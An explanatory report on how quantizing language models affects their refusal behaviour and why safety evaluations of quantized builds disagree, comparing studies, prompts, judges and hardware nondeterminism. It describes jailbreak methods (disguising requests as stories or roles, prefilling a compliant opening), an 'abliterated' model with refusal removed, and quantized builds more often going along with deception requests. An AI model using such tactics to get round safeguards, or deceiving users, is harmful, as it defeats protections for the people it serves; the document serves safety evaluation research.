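# Reproducibility of safety evaluations of quantized language models

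## What is a quantized model, and how is its safety tested?

A trained large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantizing a model means storing its weights in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4, so that the model fits into less memory. This changes nearly every weight slightly, so the quantized model behaves much like the original but not exactly like it.

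Chat models also learn in training to decline some requests, such as a request for a fraudulent email. Researchers who test the safety of a quantized copy usually check whether it still declines what the original declined. They send both versions the same few hundred requests, label the replies, and compare how often each version declines. This process involves at least half a dozen choices, which two careful teams can make differently.

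In this report, a checkpoint is a saved set of weights, identified by its repository and revision. A build is one quantized file made from a checkpoint with a particular tool and settings. The baseline is the version, normally 16-bit, that a build is compared with.

### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization software divides a model's weights into short groups and rounds each group on its own scale. MLX, Apple's library for machine learning on its own chips, finds the smallest and largest weights in a group and divides the range between them into equal steps. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* levels and 2^*b* − 1 steps, so 4 bits give 16 levels and 15 steps. MLX then replaces each weight with the number of its nearest level, which for 4 bits is a code from 0 to 15.

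This example uses a group of eight invented weights, whereas a real group in MLX has 32, 64 or 128. The smallest weight is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45, so the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05. To restore a weight, the software multiplies its code by 0.05 and adds −0.30.

| Original weight | Steps above the smallest | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
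| −0.17 | 2.6 | 3 | −0.15 | +0.02 |
| −0.04 | 5.2 | 5 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.09 | 7.8 | 8 | 0.10 | +0.01 |
| 0.21 | 10.2 | 10 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 0.33 | 12.6 | 13 | 0.35 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15.0 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The two extremes return to their exact original values. The others can be off by up to half a step, or 0.025. The same weights and settings produce the same errors every time, even though the errors look like noise.

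At 8 bits the same range has 255 steps, compared with 15 at 4 bits, so the errors shrink by a factor of 17. A standard approximation assumes that the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step of zero, which makes its variance the step size squared, divided by 12. One more bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) applies this approximation to the formats of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on ordinary computers.

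Unusually large weights are the main problem. If the last weight in the table were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the range would double, the step would grow to 0.10, and the other weights in the group would be rounded more coarsely. Smaller groups limit how many weights a large one affects, but they require more storage.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured the quantization error for MLX's default 4-bit setting in two chat models of about 3 billion weights. In the median weight matrix, the error was about 9% of the size of the weights, with both measured as the square root of the summed squares. For the eight weights above, it is nearer 6%, partly because the largest and smallest weights in a group of 64 tend to be more extreme than those in a group of eight.

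### Bits per weight

The codes alone are useless without the step size and the smallest weight. The usual names for these are the scale and the offset, and MLX needs one of each per group to turn codes back into weights. For a 16-bit model they take 16 bits apiece. With the default group of 64 weights, the sum is:

(64 × 4 + 16 + 16) / 64 = 288 / 64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

With groups of 32, the same 32 bits of overhead serve half as many weights:

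(32 × 4 + 16 + 16) / 32 = 160 / 32 = 5.0 bits per weight.

By the same reasoning, an 8-bit build with groups of 64 weights uses 8.5 bits per weight. MXFP4, a 4-bit format with groups of 32, uses only 4.25 because each group has an 8-bit scale and no offset.

A file's name is only a rough guide to its bits per weight. Kurt's "large" 3-bit file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, is 73.14% smaller than the 16-bit file, which works out to about 4.3 bits per weight. The average is above 3 because llama.cpp keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. For Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, Kurt lists roughly 4.5 bits per weight, while Kaya reports 5.00 for the builds in that study. Kurt's figure fits the main 4-bit layout, while Kaya's is an average over the whole file, including some matrices at higher precision.

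### The common formats

The method in the table is round-to-nearest, which rounds each weight to the closest level regardless of what the weight does in the model. It needs no sample text and is the default in MLX.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and of Ollama, a program built on it. The older GGUF formats use plain round-to-nearest quantization on blocks of 32 weights. Q4_0 stores one scale per block, and Q4_1 adds an offset. The newer k-quants, whose names contain a K, store scales and offsets more compactly. They divide a super-block of 256 weights into smaller blocks and quantize the scales and offsets too. In the 4-bit version, each block of 32 weights has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and the whole super-block shares two 16-bit numbers. The total is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. MLX uses the same number of bits per weight with groups of 64, so the k-quant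 has finer grouping at the same size. The letters S, M and L at the end of a name mark small, medium and large variants, which trade file size against fidelity.

GPTQ uses calibration text, a sample of ordinary writing that the software runs through the model while quantizing it. It rounds a matrix a few weights at a time, and after each rounding it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. It does this to preserve what the layer computes on the calibration text, even if a single weight moves further than it would under simple rounding.

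AWQ also uses calibration text, but to find which input channels of a layer carry the strongest signals. It scales up the weights on those channels before rounding, so that they lose less precision, and folds the opposite scaling into the neighbouring layer.

NF4 is the 4-bit format of bitsandbytes, a library that typically quantizes a 16-bit checkpoint while loading it. NF4's sixteen levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are, and further apart at the ends. Like round-to-nearest, NF4 needs no calibration text.

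Two builds with the same number of bits per weight can have quite different errors. Kaya made GPTQ builds in the same 4.50-bit layout as MLX's default and compared their errors with those of the MLX builds, matrix by matrix. The median cosine similarity was a little above 0.3, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Describing a tested model only as "4-bit" therefore does not identify which set of errors it had.

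### One request through a test

The rate a safety test reports depends a good deal on how its prompts are worded. Kaya's main test of unprompted behaviour used 400 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that disguises harmful requests with stories, roles and other devices to get past a model's training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) took its refusal prompts from AdvBench, where the requests are blunt. A model may well refuse a blunt request for an email that impersonates a bank and asks customers for their passwords, but write the same email for a user who claims to be a novelist.

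A chat template wraps each request in special markers that show the model where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Templates can also add text. The one for Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, inserts a default system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), and Llama's inserts the current date. Kaya kept the date constant so that the same request would produce the same input every day. The next choice is whether to use the default template and how to handle the text it adds.

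Then the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Researchers can leave this to the serving stack, the software that loads the model and generates replies, or they can convert the text once and send the numbers. For the comparison with llama.cpp, Kaya sent the numbers and checked that the server had processed as many tokens as it received. This removes one possible difference between the two programs, which might otherwise tokenize the same prompt differently.

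The model generates its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours the more likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*. Kaya's main runs used greedy decoding, and a side experiment used sampling with temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20.

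The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters most when a model is close to undecided. Suppose the first word of a reply is "I", as in "I can't help with that", with probability 0.52, and "Sure" with probability 0.48. With greedy decoding, the model refuses every time. With sampling at temperature 1, it starts with "Sure" in 48% of runs. If quantization shifts the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51, the greedy reply changes from refusal to compliance, while the share of sampled replies that start with "Sure" rises only from 48% to 51%. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a different first word can lead to a very different reply. Anyone can rerun a greedy test on the same setup, but greedy decoding can turn small changes in probability into all-or-nothing changes on individual prompts. Chat services generally use sampling, so greedy results are also less representative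 of what users see.

At this stage, testers also decide how long replies can be and whether the model writes the start of its own reply. Kaya stopped replies at 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from one 4-bit build reached that limit in one of the tests. In a second test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, a technique known as prefilling. This measures how easily a compliant opening overcomes the model's refusal, not whether the model would have refused without it.

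A judge then labels the reply. The judge may be a person, a keyword rule that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", or another language model. Kaya's main judge, a larger Qwen2.5 model, labeled replies as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and the first two counted as compliance. Kadadekar's main judge, a Gemma model from Google, labeled each reply as either refusal or compliance. A reply that warns about fraud and then drafts half of the email would fit Kaya's "partly complying" label, but Kadadekar's scheme has no label between refusal and compliance.

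The last step is to count how often each version complied. In Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the 16-bit baseline complied with 45.0% of the 400 prompts and the default 4-bit build with 34.8%. The shift, or difference between the two rates, is a drop of 10.3 percentage points. Because both versions saw the same prompts, their responses can also be compared prompt by prompt. On 54 prompts only the baseline complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did. The difference between these counts, 41 prompts out of 400, is the shift. Their sum, 67 prompts or about 17%, is the churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. If quantization were equally likely to change a label in either direction, a split as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur less than once in a million tries. A reader given only the two rates could calculate the shift, but not the churn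 or these odds.

Studies also differ in the baseline they use for comparison. Kaya compared the llama.cpp builds with a 16-bit version running in llama.cpp, and the MLX builds with a 16-bit version running in MLX, so that differences between the two programs would not be mistaken for effects of quantization. Kadadekar used a 16-bit baseline where one was available and otherwise the most precise version in the set, so the baseline may itself be quantized.

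### Repeatable, reproducible, valid

"Reliable" can refer to any of three properties of a test result, and a result can have one without the others.

Repeatability means that the same setup gives the same result, and it is the easiest to check. For each of two models, Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same 16-bit weights with greedy decoding, and every reply matched its first version token for token.

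Reproducibility means that another team can obtain the result from the published record. It depends more on the write-up than on the model. For example, a team could fix the date in Llama's template, rerun its test every day for a month and get identical numbers, but nobody else could rebuild the exact input if the write-up didn't give the date.

A test result is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. A prefilled test can be repeatable but not valid. Suppose a researcher starts every reply with "Sure, here is" and counts refusals with a keyword rule that checks only the opening words. The rule will find no refusals in the 16-bit model, the 4-bit build or any later rerun. These results agree perfectly, but they don't measure refusal because the rule checks only words the researcher wrote. Kaya ruled out keyword detection in the prefilled test for this reason.

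The problem also occurs in practice. Kadadekar labelled the same models' replies with both a keyword rule and a model judge, and for one 4-bit build of Mistral-7B the two refusal rates were 65 percentage points apart. At least one of the methods must therefore measure refusal poorly, even if both give the same results every time. The gap does not show which was right, and neither method uses a human reader.

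### Why the tested model is often not the one people run

Developers train and release their models at 16-bit precision or higher, on data-centre hardware with enough memory to hold them. That version is the natural one to evaluate. All the quantized builds are made from it, so it also seems the fairest single version to score.

Many users cannot run the 16-bit model. According to Kurt, 16-bit models with 8 to 70 billion weights commonly need tens to hundreds of gigabytes of memory, more than most personal computers have, while a 4-bit copy needs less than a third of that. Such copies are also very easy to make. In llama.cpp it takes one command, which names the input file, the output file and the format, and the person who runs it often has no connection with the developer. Kurt made 13 different builds of a single checkpoint this way, without using other quantization methods such as AWQ,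 GPTQ or NF4. To test every copy in circulation, a developer would first have to find out which copies exist.

Many people also believe the extra testing would be wasted. Those who do check a build mostly check whether it is still capable, and good 4-bit builds usually are. Kadadekar describes the resulting habit of running quality benchmarks first and testing safety later, if at all. Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, makes the same complaint from a policy perspective in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026). Ferrara argues that the compressed build simply inherits the original's evaluation, even though an evaluation is valid only for the exact model tested.

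Requiring a separate safety test for every build may be too strict. Nobody retests a model after copying it to another disk, and an 8-bit build, whose errors are 17 times smaller than those at 4 bits, might deserve some of the trust placed in the original model. But applying the original's safety results to a quantized build requires evidence about refusals, because a build can keep its benchmark scores and still answer the bank-email request differently. The direct test is to run both on the same prompts. Several teams have done this, with conflicting results.

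## Do published tests of quantized models agree?

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B, and their results conflict. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate fell by 22.7 percentage points under AWQ and by 20.9 under GPTQ. Kaya's GPTQ build instead complied with the held-out jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often than the baseline. Compliance fell by 10.3 points under the MLX default and rose by only 1.0 point under AWQ, which is well within chance.

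The most obvious possible explanation is the difference in prompts, since a build could become laxer with Kadadekar's blunt AdvBench requests and stricter with Kaya's disguised ones. Kaya provides a partial check, having also given the default build 562 harmful requests with no disguise and no prefilled opening. Compliance fell there too, from 6.4% to 4.4%, but the drop is not significant after a correction for the number of tests, and Kaya did not run the AWQ and GPTQ builds on these requests. Still, the result does not suggest that blunt wording turns a small fall in compliance into a rise of 20 points.

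The two studies also measured different things. Kadadekar's figures of 22.7 and 20.9 are changes in "direct refusal", which probably comes from the keyword rule. The paper separately reports refusal as labelled by the model judge. The two measures can differ a lot. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, direct refusal fell by 68.2 points, but the largest change in judged refusal for any GPTQ build was 51.4. Kadadekar's tables give only the maximum judged change for each format, so readers cannot tell how much judged refusal changed for Llama-3.2-3B.

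The studies agree on the Q4_K_M format. Kadadekar made Q4_K_M builds of six models, including Llama-3.2-3B, and none of them changed judged refusal by more than 2.7 points. Kaya's Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.5 points more often than its baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +6.0. The studies conflict on AWQ and GPTQ, but the two researchers tested different files under the same format names. Kadadekar used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries to make the builds, and Kaya used MLX's own versions of the two methods.

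Lower compliance does not make Kaya's default build safer either. Kaya also sent it 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and it refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% for the baseline. On 250 plainly worded safe requests, the two versions refused about equally often. The build seems to refuse jailbreak-style requests more often than the baseline does, whether or not the underlying request is harmful.

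### Three tests of Qwen3-4B

Three other tests concern models called Qwen3-4B. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) compared the 16-bit model with 8-bit, AWQ and INT4 builds. The INT4 build used simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 128 weights. They used 300 prompts from each benchmark, with five worked examples before each prompt, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label the replies. On DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive, the INT4 build went along with 53.7% of requests, 11.0 points more than the 16-bit model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, it carried out 19.0%, up from 14.7%.

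The second of these increases is weak evidence, because it amounts to 13 more replies out of 300. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each test once and calculated no intervals, which they list as a limitation. The deception rate of their 8-bit build rose by 4.3 points, the same amount as the INT4 build's SORRY-Bench rate, which also shows how easily such rates can change. The 11.0-point rise in deception is clearer evidence.

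In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) found no change in the same model's rate of harmful replies to 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They scored replies from 0 to 1 with a small model trained for the task and counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. The 16-bit model and the NF4 build each had a harm rate of 4.8%, or about 15 replies. Refusals, which they identified with a keyword rule, rose from 70.6% to 72.8%.

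Kaya tested a different checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and its default 4-bit build showed no significant shift in either main test. In the test with prefilled openings, harmful output fell by 1.6 points. On the held-out jailbreak prompts, compliance rose by 3.8 points (95% interval +0.2 to +7.5), but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts had suggested a rise of 10.0 points, most of which disappeared on the held-out prompts.

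These findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. In Kaya's secondary test on SORRY-Bench, compliance rose by 3.8 points (interval +1.8 to +6.0). Agnihotri and colleagues measured a similar rise of 4.3 points on the same benchmark with a different checkpoint, quantizer and judge. They call their result a significant degradation of the model's safeguards, while Kaya describes the model as showing no significant shift. The 4.3 figure is imprecise, so the match could be luck, but the two studies do not contradict each other on these prompts.

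A test in which nearly every reply is judged the same way can miss a change that harder prompts would reveal. This could also explain the unchanged harm rate in *Silent Alarm*. StrongREJECT asks for forbidden things openly, and the model gave a harmful answer only 15 times in 313, which left little for quantization to alter. Kaya also found almost no change with undisguised requests and no prefilling, where compliance was 0.4% for the 16-bit model and 0.5% at 4 bits.

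The results differ more for Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model in the family. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the INT4 build carried out 77.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, up 20.9 points, while Prosvirnin and colleagues found that their NF4 build's harm rate fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. But a simple check for repeated phrases classed 42% of the INT4 build's replies as incoherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits. Since 42% and 77.6% add up to more than 100%, at least 19% of all replies must have been both incoherent by this check and "fulfilled" according to the judge, an overlap nearly as large as the whole 20.9-point increase.

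### The results side by side

The table gives changes in percentage points from each study's own baseline. A fall in refusal, or a rise in compliance, fulfilment or harm, points towards a less safe model.

| Study | Model | Build | Prompts | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | AdvBench | Probably a keyword rule | Refusal −22.7 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | AdvBench | Probably a keyword rule | Refusal −20.9 |
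| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-3B | Q4_K_M | AdvBench | Gemma 3 12B | Refusal within 2.7 of baseline |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | MLX default | 400 from WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance −10.3 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | 400 from WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance +1.0 (not significant) |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 400 from WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance −5.2 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Q4_K_M | 400 from WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance +2.5 (not significant) |
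| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | INT4 | 300 from DeceptionBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Deception +11.0 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | INT4 | 300 from SORRY-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Fulfilment +4.3 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 300 from SORRY-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Fulfilment −3.7 |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | NF4 | 313 from StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT grader | Harm 0.0 |
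| Kaya | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | MLX default | 400 from WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance +3.8 (not significant) |
| Kaya | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | MLX default | SORRY-Bench | Qwen2.5-14B | Compliance +3.8 |

### Retained quality does not show retained safety

Kadadekar studied whether a developer can skip the safety test when a quantized model still scores well on quality. The study covered six models, including Llama-3.2-3B, from four families (Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen), each with at most about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar evaluated 51 versions: a range of GGUF files down to 2 bits, five AWQ builds, six GPTQ builds and the baselines. Each version answered one set of prompts for quality and another for safety. The quality scores measured how closely a reply matched a reference answer in meaning (BERTScore) or wording (ROUGE-L), and how coherent it was.

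Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while refusal falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition, and seven of them were AWQ or GPTQ. A tenth, the 2-bit build of Mistral-7B, narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points. The two Llama-3.2-3B builds are typical. BERTScore fell by 0.8 points under AWQ and not at all under GPTQ, so a developer who checked only quality would have approved both.

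The rate of such failures depends strongly on the format. Only two of the 34 non-baseline GGUF builds were hidden dangers, one at 3 bits and one at 2, compared with seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Kadadekar's full protocol rejected nine of those 11. The quality check would have missed no hidden dangers among the GGUF builds of 4 bits or more. The full protocol still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, and Kadadekar does not treat the format as safe in general.

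The most extreme results are somewhat suspect. In Llama-3.2-1B, refusal fell by 61.8 points under AWQ and 68.2 under GPTQ, while BERTScore rose by more than 8 points in both. Rounding weights is unlikely to improve a model that much. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in Ollama and made the other builds with different libraries, so something besides the weights, such as the tokenizer files or chat template, may also have changed. If so, anyone who runs those files with that software would still see the drop in refusal, but quantization may not be the cause.

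Kadadekar's other argument is weaker. For each of six models, the study correlated every quality measure with every safety measure across the quantized versions. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would share a sign only once in 32 times. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore have mixed signs by chance. The result is still evidence against a dependable link between quality and safety, but the hidden-danger builds are better evidence because they are actual cases in which the shortcut fails.

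Kaya reached a similar conclusion with another measure of capability, the probability a build assigns to the 16-bit model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. Of the three models tested, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least on this measure at 4 bits, yet it had the largest shift on jailbreak prompts. The MXFP4 format lost the most in every model, but in the prefilled test it lowered Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by only 0.7 points, while the default build raised it by 6.2 points.

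A multiple-choice safety benchmark can miss a loss of refusal, because a model may still recognise safe answers after it has become less likely to give them. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) included an "abliterated" copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been altered to remove the internal signal that triggers refusals. The copy and the original both scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. When the two models wrote replies to provocative questions, 93.1% of the original's replies were safe, compared with 63.3% of the abliterated copy's.

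Two of the studies propose warning signs that take less work to check. Kadadekar noticed that builds that refuse less often also word their remaining refusals less uniformly, and combined four measures of this uniformity into an index. At Kadadekar's cutoff, the index flagged all ten hidden and near-hidden dangers and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. However, Kadadekar set the weights and the cutoff on those same builds, and advises recalibrating the index before using it elsewhere.

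*Silent Alarm* takes its warning sign from inside the model, just before the reply begins. The method identifies which words the model is closest to producing and checks how well words about danger or compliance separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. By this measure, 4-bit quantization reduced the safety margin of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the margin can shrink before harmful replies become more common. Their data do not yet support this, since the harm rate did not rise in any of the three models.

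### The safest format depends on the model

Kharinaev and colleagues compared several quantization methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Besides AWQ, they used QUIK, which leaves a few important parts of each matrix unquantized, and QUIP# and AQLM, which quantize small groups of weights together. Each version answered 1,067 questions that the team had selected for difficulty, and a larger Gemma model judged the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies it judged safe.

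| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a ranking of methods from one model may not hold for another. These rankings come from the model judge alone, because the paper reports human ratings for only one 4-bit build, QUIK on Llama. The raters judged 90.8% of its replies safe, compared with 90.6% for the 16-bit model. Bit count is also an unreliable guide to safety, because the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QUIP# build did.

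### Where the studies agree

All the studies that tested 8-bit builds found mostly small changes in refusal or harm. Judged refusal changed by at most 2.6 points in Kadadekar's four Q8_0 builds, and Kaya found no significant shift at 8 bits after correction. In *Silent Alarm*, the largest change in harm rate at 8 bits was 2.9 points. The main exception is a 4.3-point rise in deception that Agnihotri and colleagues found in a single run.

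Published tests also agree that very low precision is risky. Kadadekar's protocol rejected three of the six 2-bit GGUF builds. In the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, human raters judged 13.5% of replies from the 2-bit QUIP# build of Llama-3.1-8B unsafe, up from 7.4% at 16 bits. Another 6.3% of the 2-bit build's replies were gibberish or repetition, which they classed as neither safe nor unsafe.

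The studies mostly stop agreeing at 4 bits. Q4_K_M had little effect on refusal in the two studies that tested it, but results for AWQ, GPTQ and simple rounding vary in both size and direction. Earlier results were also mixed. Kharinaev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals, and Kaya cites a 2026 audit by Prasad and Pal in which some quantized models refused more.

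### Differences in method that could explain the rest

Published results may differ because the tests used different weights. Two people can apply AWQ or GPTQ to the same checkpoint and get different files if their calibration texts differ. *Q-resafe* (2025), which measured how often quantized models carry out harmful instructions, treats the data used in quantization as a possible safety risk. It also covers quantization-aware training, in which the developer trains the model further to cope with lower precision. This training can change a model's behaviour in ways that rounding alone would not, so results from models trained this way may not apply to an ordinary GGUF or AWQ file. Kaya found in a direct test that the particular pattern of rounding errors matters.

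The software that runs the model may also contribute. Unlike Kaya, Kadadekar changed the software along with the format, so a fault in how one program prepares prompts would look like an effect of the format.

Prompts matter partly because they determine how often the baseline complies. In Kaya's tests, the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts but only 6.4% of the undisguised requests. Quantization therefore could not have lowered compliance with the undisguised requests by 10.3 points.

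The choice of judge can change both the measured rates and the gap between the 16-bit and quantized models. In a separate experiment on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, Agnihotri and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the benchmark's own judge. The 16-bit Qwen3-4B was judged to carry out 35.9% of the requests, compared with 14.7% in the first test, and the increase at INT4 was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.3. The paper attributes these differences to the judge.

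The tests also differ in less visible settings. Agnihotri and colleagues placed five worked examples before each prompt, which could make a model more or less willing to comply. Neither Kaya nor Prosvirnin and colleagues describe using such examples. Qwen3-4B also has an optional reasoning mode, which Prosvirnin and colleagues switched off, but Agnihotri and colleagues do not state how they set it. Some of the remaining differences are probably due to chance, particularly where a result is based on a dozen replies.

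Readers cannot tell from the published numbers how much each of these factors contributes, because no two studies ran the same file on the same prompts with the same judge. Even the two most similar tests, both of the original Qwen3-4B, differ in quantizer, prompts, judge and worked examples. To find the cause of a disagreement, someone would have to take one team's build and change one of these at a time.

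## How much do results vary when nothing important has changed?

A tester who runs another team's build with different prompts or software will probably get a different result. To tell whether the change caused the difference, the tester first needs to know how much results vary when nothing important changes. With greedy decoding they should not vary at all, and Kaya's reruns on a single Apple computer matched token for token. But reruns on data-centre hardware often do not match.

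### Why greedy decoding can give different text

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can store 1.0, but the next larger number it can store is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, whose exact sum is 1.0043. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1.0 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first, the result rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.0. FP32, the 32-bit format, has much finer steps and gives the same total in both orders, although other FP32 sums can still differ in their last digits.

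A model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token. A GPU, the type of processor that usually runs large models, splits these sums into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and combines the results. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the work, and the batch size (the number of prompts processed together). Testers often choose these for speed or availability and do not report them.

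The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the replies diverged from there.

### How much hardware and batch size matter

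Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. In BF16, its replies to over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, differed between at least two setups. In FP32, its replies differed for only 2.2% of the problems.

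Scores varied most on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, where this model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the standard deviation was 1.92 points on AIME'24 and 0.94 on MATH500. Longer replies have more places to diverge, and the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the chat models. Replies in safety tests are usually closer to the chat models' length, but the first few words often determine whether a model refuses, so one early difference can change the result.

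Running everything in FP32 removes most of this variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It kept the share of diverging replies below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over 50 runs of each setting on a single processor, using four models and four types of hardware. Most probabilities hardly changed between runs. The variation was substantial only for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and was similar for all the models and types of hardware.

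A model converts its internal scores into probabilities, and rounding the scores changes those probabilities most when they are nearly even. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of each depends on the gap between their scores. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a token at 50% rises to 52.5%, but a token at 99% rises only to 99.1%. A model that firmly refuses a blunt request should therefore refuse it on any hardware. Its reply to a disguised request may be less stable if refusing and complying are about equally likely.

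Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found more in large ones. They may have measured different effects, because Yuan and colleagues compared runs on two and four GPUs, while Fu and colleagues used one processor and filled the batch with randomly chosen questions. Neither study identifies a batch size that can be assumed harmless.

### How often a refusal changes

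Kadadekar tested the effect of batching on refusals in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026). In the first experiment, 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch, compared with 0.14% of labels on capability tests. But a review of 63 apparent changes found that the model had behaved differently in only 17, which lowered the estimate to 0.16%. A follow-up with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more often than capability labels.

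The same study tested a remedy. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, has an optional batch-invariant mode, in which the batch does not affect the calculation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which a label had changed before. In the standard mode 22 of the changes recurred, and in the batch-invariant mode none did.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found much more variation. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, to four chat models, using vLLM in batches of 32. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the starting number for the software's random choices, and it should have no effect at temperature 0. Yet at that temperature, Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%.

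Some of the changed labels came from the judge. Larsen's judge for these comparisons, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so it could label the same text differently each time. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts whose five replies were identical. If it were equally inconsistent on the rest, it alone would produce mixed labels on about 51 of the 876 prompts, and Larsen observed 81. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gave mixed labels to only 1 of the 643 prompts with identical replies.

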